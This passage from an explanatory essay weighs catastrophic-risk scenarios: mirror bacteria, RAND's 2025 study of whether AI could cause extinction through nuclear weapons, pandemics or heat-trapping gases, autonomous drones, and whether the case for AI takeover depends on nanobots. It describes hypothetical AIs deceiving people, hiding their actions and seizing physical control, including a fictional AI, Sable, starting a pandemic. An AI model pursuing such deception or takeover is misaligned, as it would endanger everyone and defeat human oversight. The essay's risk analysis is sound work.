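Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and Adamala and colleagues thought it would probably take at least another decade. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Sebastian Oehm, one of Adamala's co-authors, says that a maker would need "the ingredients and the recipe". Chemists can't produce mirror versions of all the parts of a cell, and biologists haven't assembled even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for US lawmakers, also says that creating mirror life isn't technically feasible at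 present. Even so, researchers are much closer to a mirror bacterium than to a diamond nanobot. Ordinary bacteria show that a mirror bacterium would work, but no living thing shows the same for a diamond nanobot.

Scientists responded quickly to the warning. In a 2025 Think Global Health article, two of its authors wrote that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working openly with China because secrecy would be impractical and destabilising. In March 2026, however, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded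 that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

Other scientists think the danger is less certain. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop held in September 2025 at the request of a fund that eleven of the Science authors advise. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. The Academies endorsed neither view. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, so they should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test both claims without making anything close to a mirror bacterium, and some organisations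 now offer grants for such work.

bhauth, who argued that any working replicator would turn out to be a cell, isn't very worried about mirror life either. A reader had asked whether it proved that evolution had left some designs unexplored. bhauth answered that mirror life would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life, only perhaps harder for immune systems to deal with, and saw no scientific reason for the sudden concern. bhauth is probably right about efficiency, but the warning doesn't depend on it, since the mirror strain in the pond spreads despite growing more slowly than its rivals. And bhauth agrees that nobody should try to make mirror life, because it would bring no real benefit, and considers artificial pathogens in general a major concern.

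### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and considered whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

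Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the usable farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss, and Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The report is more cautious than Vermeer. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team says it could not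 determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry already makes gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that enough of these gases would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people, and called this "a true extinction threat". The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic produced each year, but someone would have to make it without international monitors stopping them. The team also found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

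To succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its actions, and keep running after humans had died out. The last requirement is a serious difficulty for an AI that depends on power stations and data centres run by people, because its electricity supply would fail as those people died.

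The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team had not explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction at whatever pace it chose.

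The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. The Dutch surrendered because of what that army could do next, so an AI would need a comparable force or some substitute for one. But the Observatory is right that loss of control could come first and require far fewer deaths. The RAND team did not set out to measure that risk, and it did not analyse nanobots.

### *Slaughterbots* and the drones that followed

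The film *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute made with the AI researcher Stuart Russell in 2017, shows a weapon that needs no new science. Palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill chosen targets, including politicians and students. At the end, Russell calls for a ban on autonomous weapons.

A drone of that size avoids most of a nanobot's problems, because it has room for a camera, a radio and a battery and can fly against a breeze. It can't copy itself, so the size of a swarm depends on how many drones factories can make.

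Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, criticised the film in IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that the basic technology was feasible but doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians or fail to develop defences. He also doubted that terrorists could get large numbers of the drones and coordinate an attack. Russell and three colleagues from the Institute replied in the same magazine. Without a treaty to prevent it, they expected arms makers to mass-produce the drones, which would then spread. They did not trust defences to protect whole populations.

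The war in Ukraine has supported parts of both arguments. The film's makers were right about mass production. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made about two million drones in 2024, and by 2025 many estimates attributed most casualties at the front to drones. United Nations investigators found that Russian forces had used small drones to attack civilians in the Kherson region, so Scharre was too confident that governments would spare civilians. But he was right that defenders would adapt. Both armies use jamming, nets and guns against drones, although some newer models are immune to jamming. People still pilot most of the drones, and by the end of 2025 no terrorist group had carried out anything like the attacks in the film.

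Making one drone for every person alive would take more than 4,000 years at a rate of two million a year. Drones are already a serious weapon, but an AI that wanted to kill everyone with them would first need a much larger drone industry.

### Whether the case for AI risk depends on nanobots

Yudkowsky offers nanobots as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he doesn't think his case depends on them. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, he and Soares say their best guess is that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. If they are right, any list of routes people can draw up, including RAND's, will underestimate the danger.

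bhauth finds this kind of argument unpersuasive. An AI might find a way to build grey goo that no chemist has thought of, bhauth writes, but it might equally find a way to travel faster than light. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because known physics forbids faster-than-light travel and doesn't forbid nanobots. Still, an unknown invention can't tell anyone how large the risk is. bhauth calls worrying about grey goo a waste of time, but adds that a superintelligent AI might well have plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

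The two therefore agree on more than their argument about diamond suggests. An AI needs only one route that works, so ruling out nanobots lowers the overall risk only by whatever they added to it. Kraus sees three open questions in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument: how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built a superintelligence. Only the second has much to do with nanobots, and even there, Sable starts a pandemic before it invents them.

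Nanobots matter to the argument because they would replace the people who keep an AI running. Without them, the AI would need ordinary robots, mines and factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The claim that an AI with few resources could kill everyone quickly and without warning therefore depends heavily on nanobots or something equally powerful, while the claim that an AI could gradually take control does not. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, for instance with better security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and a slower takeover would give them more chances.

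Some critics think implausible examples and unsupported assumptions make the whole warning less convincing. The reviewer for Transformer accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but says too many of their assumptions lack justification and the book's flaws undermine its message. The review mainly criticizes the prose and the book's case that an AI with different goals would necessarily exterminate people. Collier's remark about diamond-strength machines is closer to a criticism of the nanobots themselves.

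Leaving out examples causes a different problem. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND contained no detailed plan for an AI takeover, and readers complained. One wrote that the group "could have done with a concrete example", and another thought it should have started by describing a method RAND had missed. Yudkowsky gave a concrete example in 2022, diamond bacteria, and critics have attacked its chemistry since. A pandemic would be more believable, but a detailed account of one might help somebody cause it. Describing diamond bacteria doesn't carry that risk yet, because nobody can build them.

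The choice of example also affects which precautions seem worthwhile. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever turned against people. RAND has separately proposed nine measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, according to Axios. For nanobots, the main proposals are still those Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler made more than twenty years ago.
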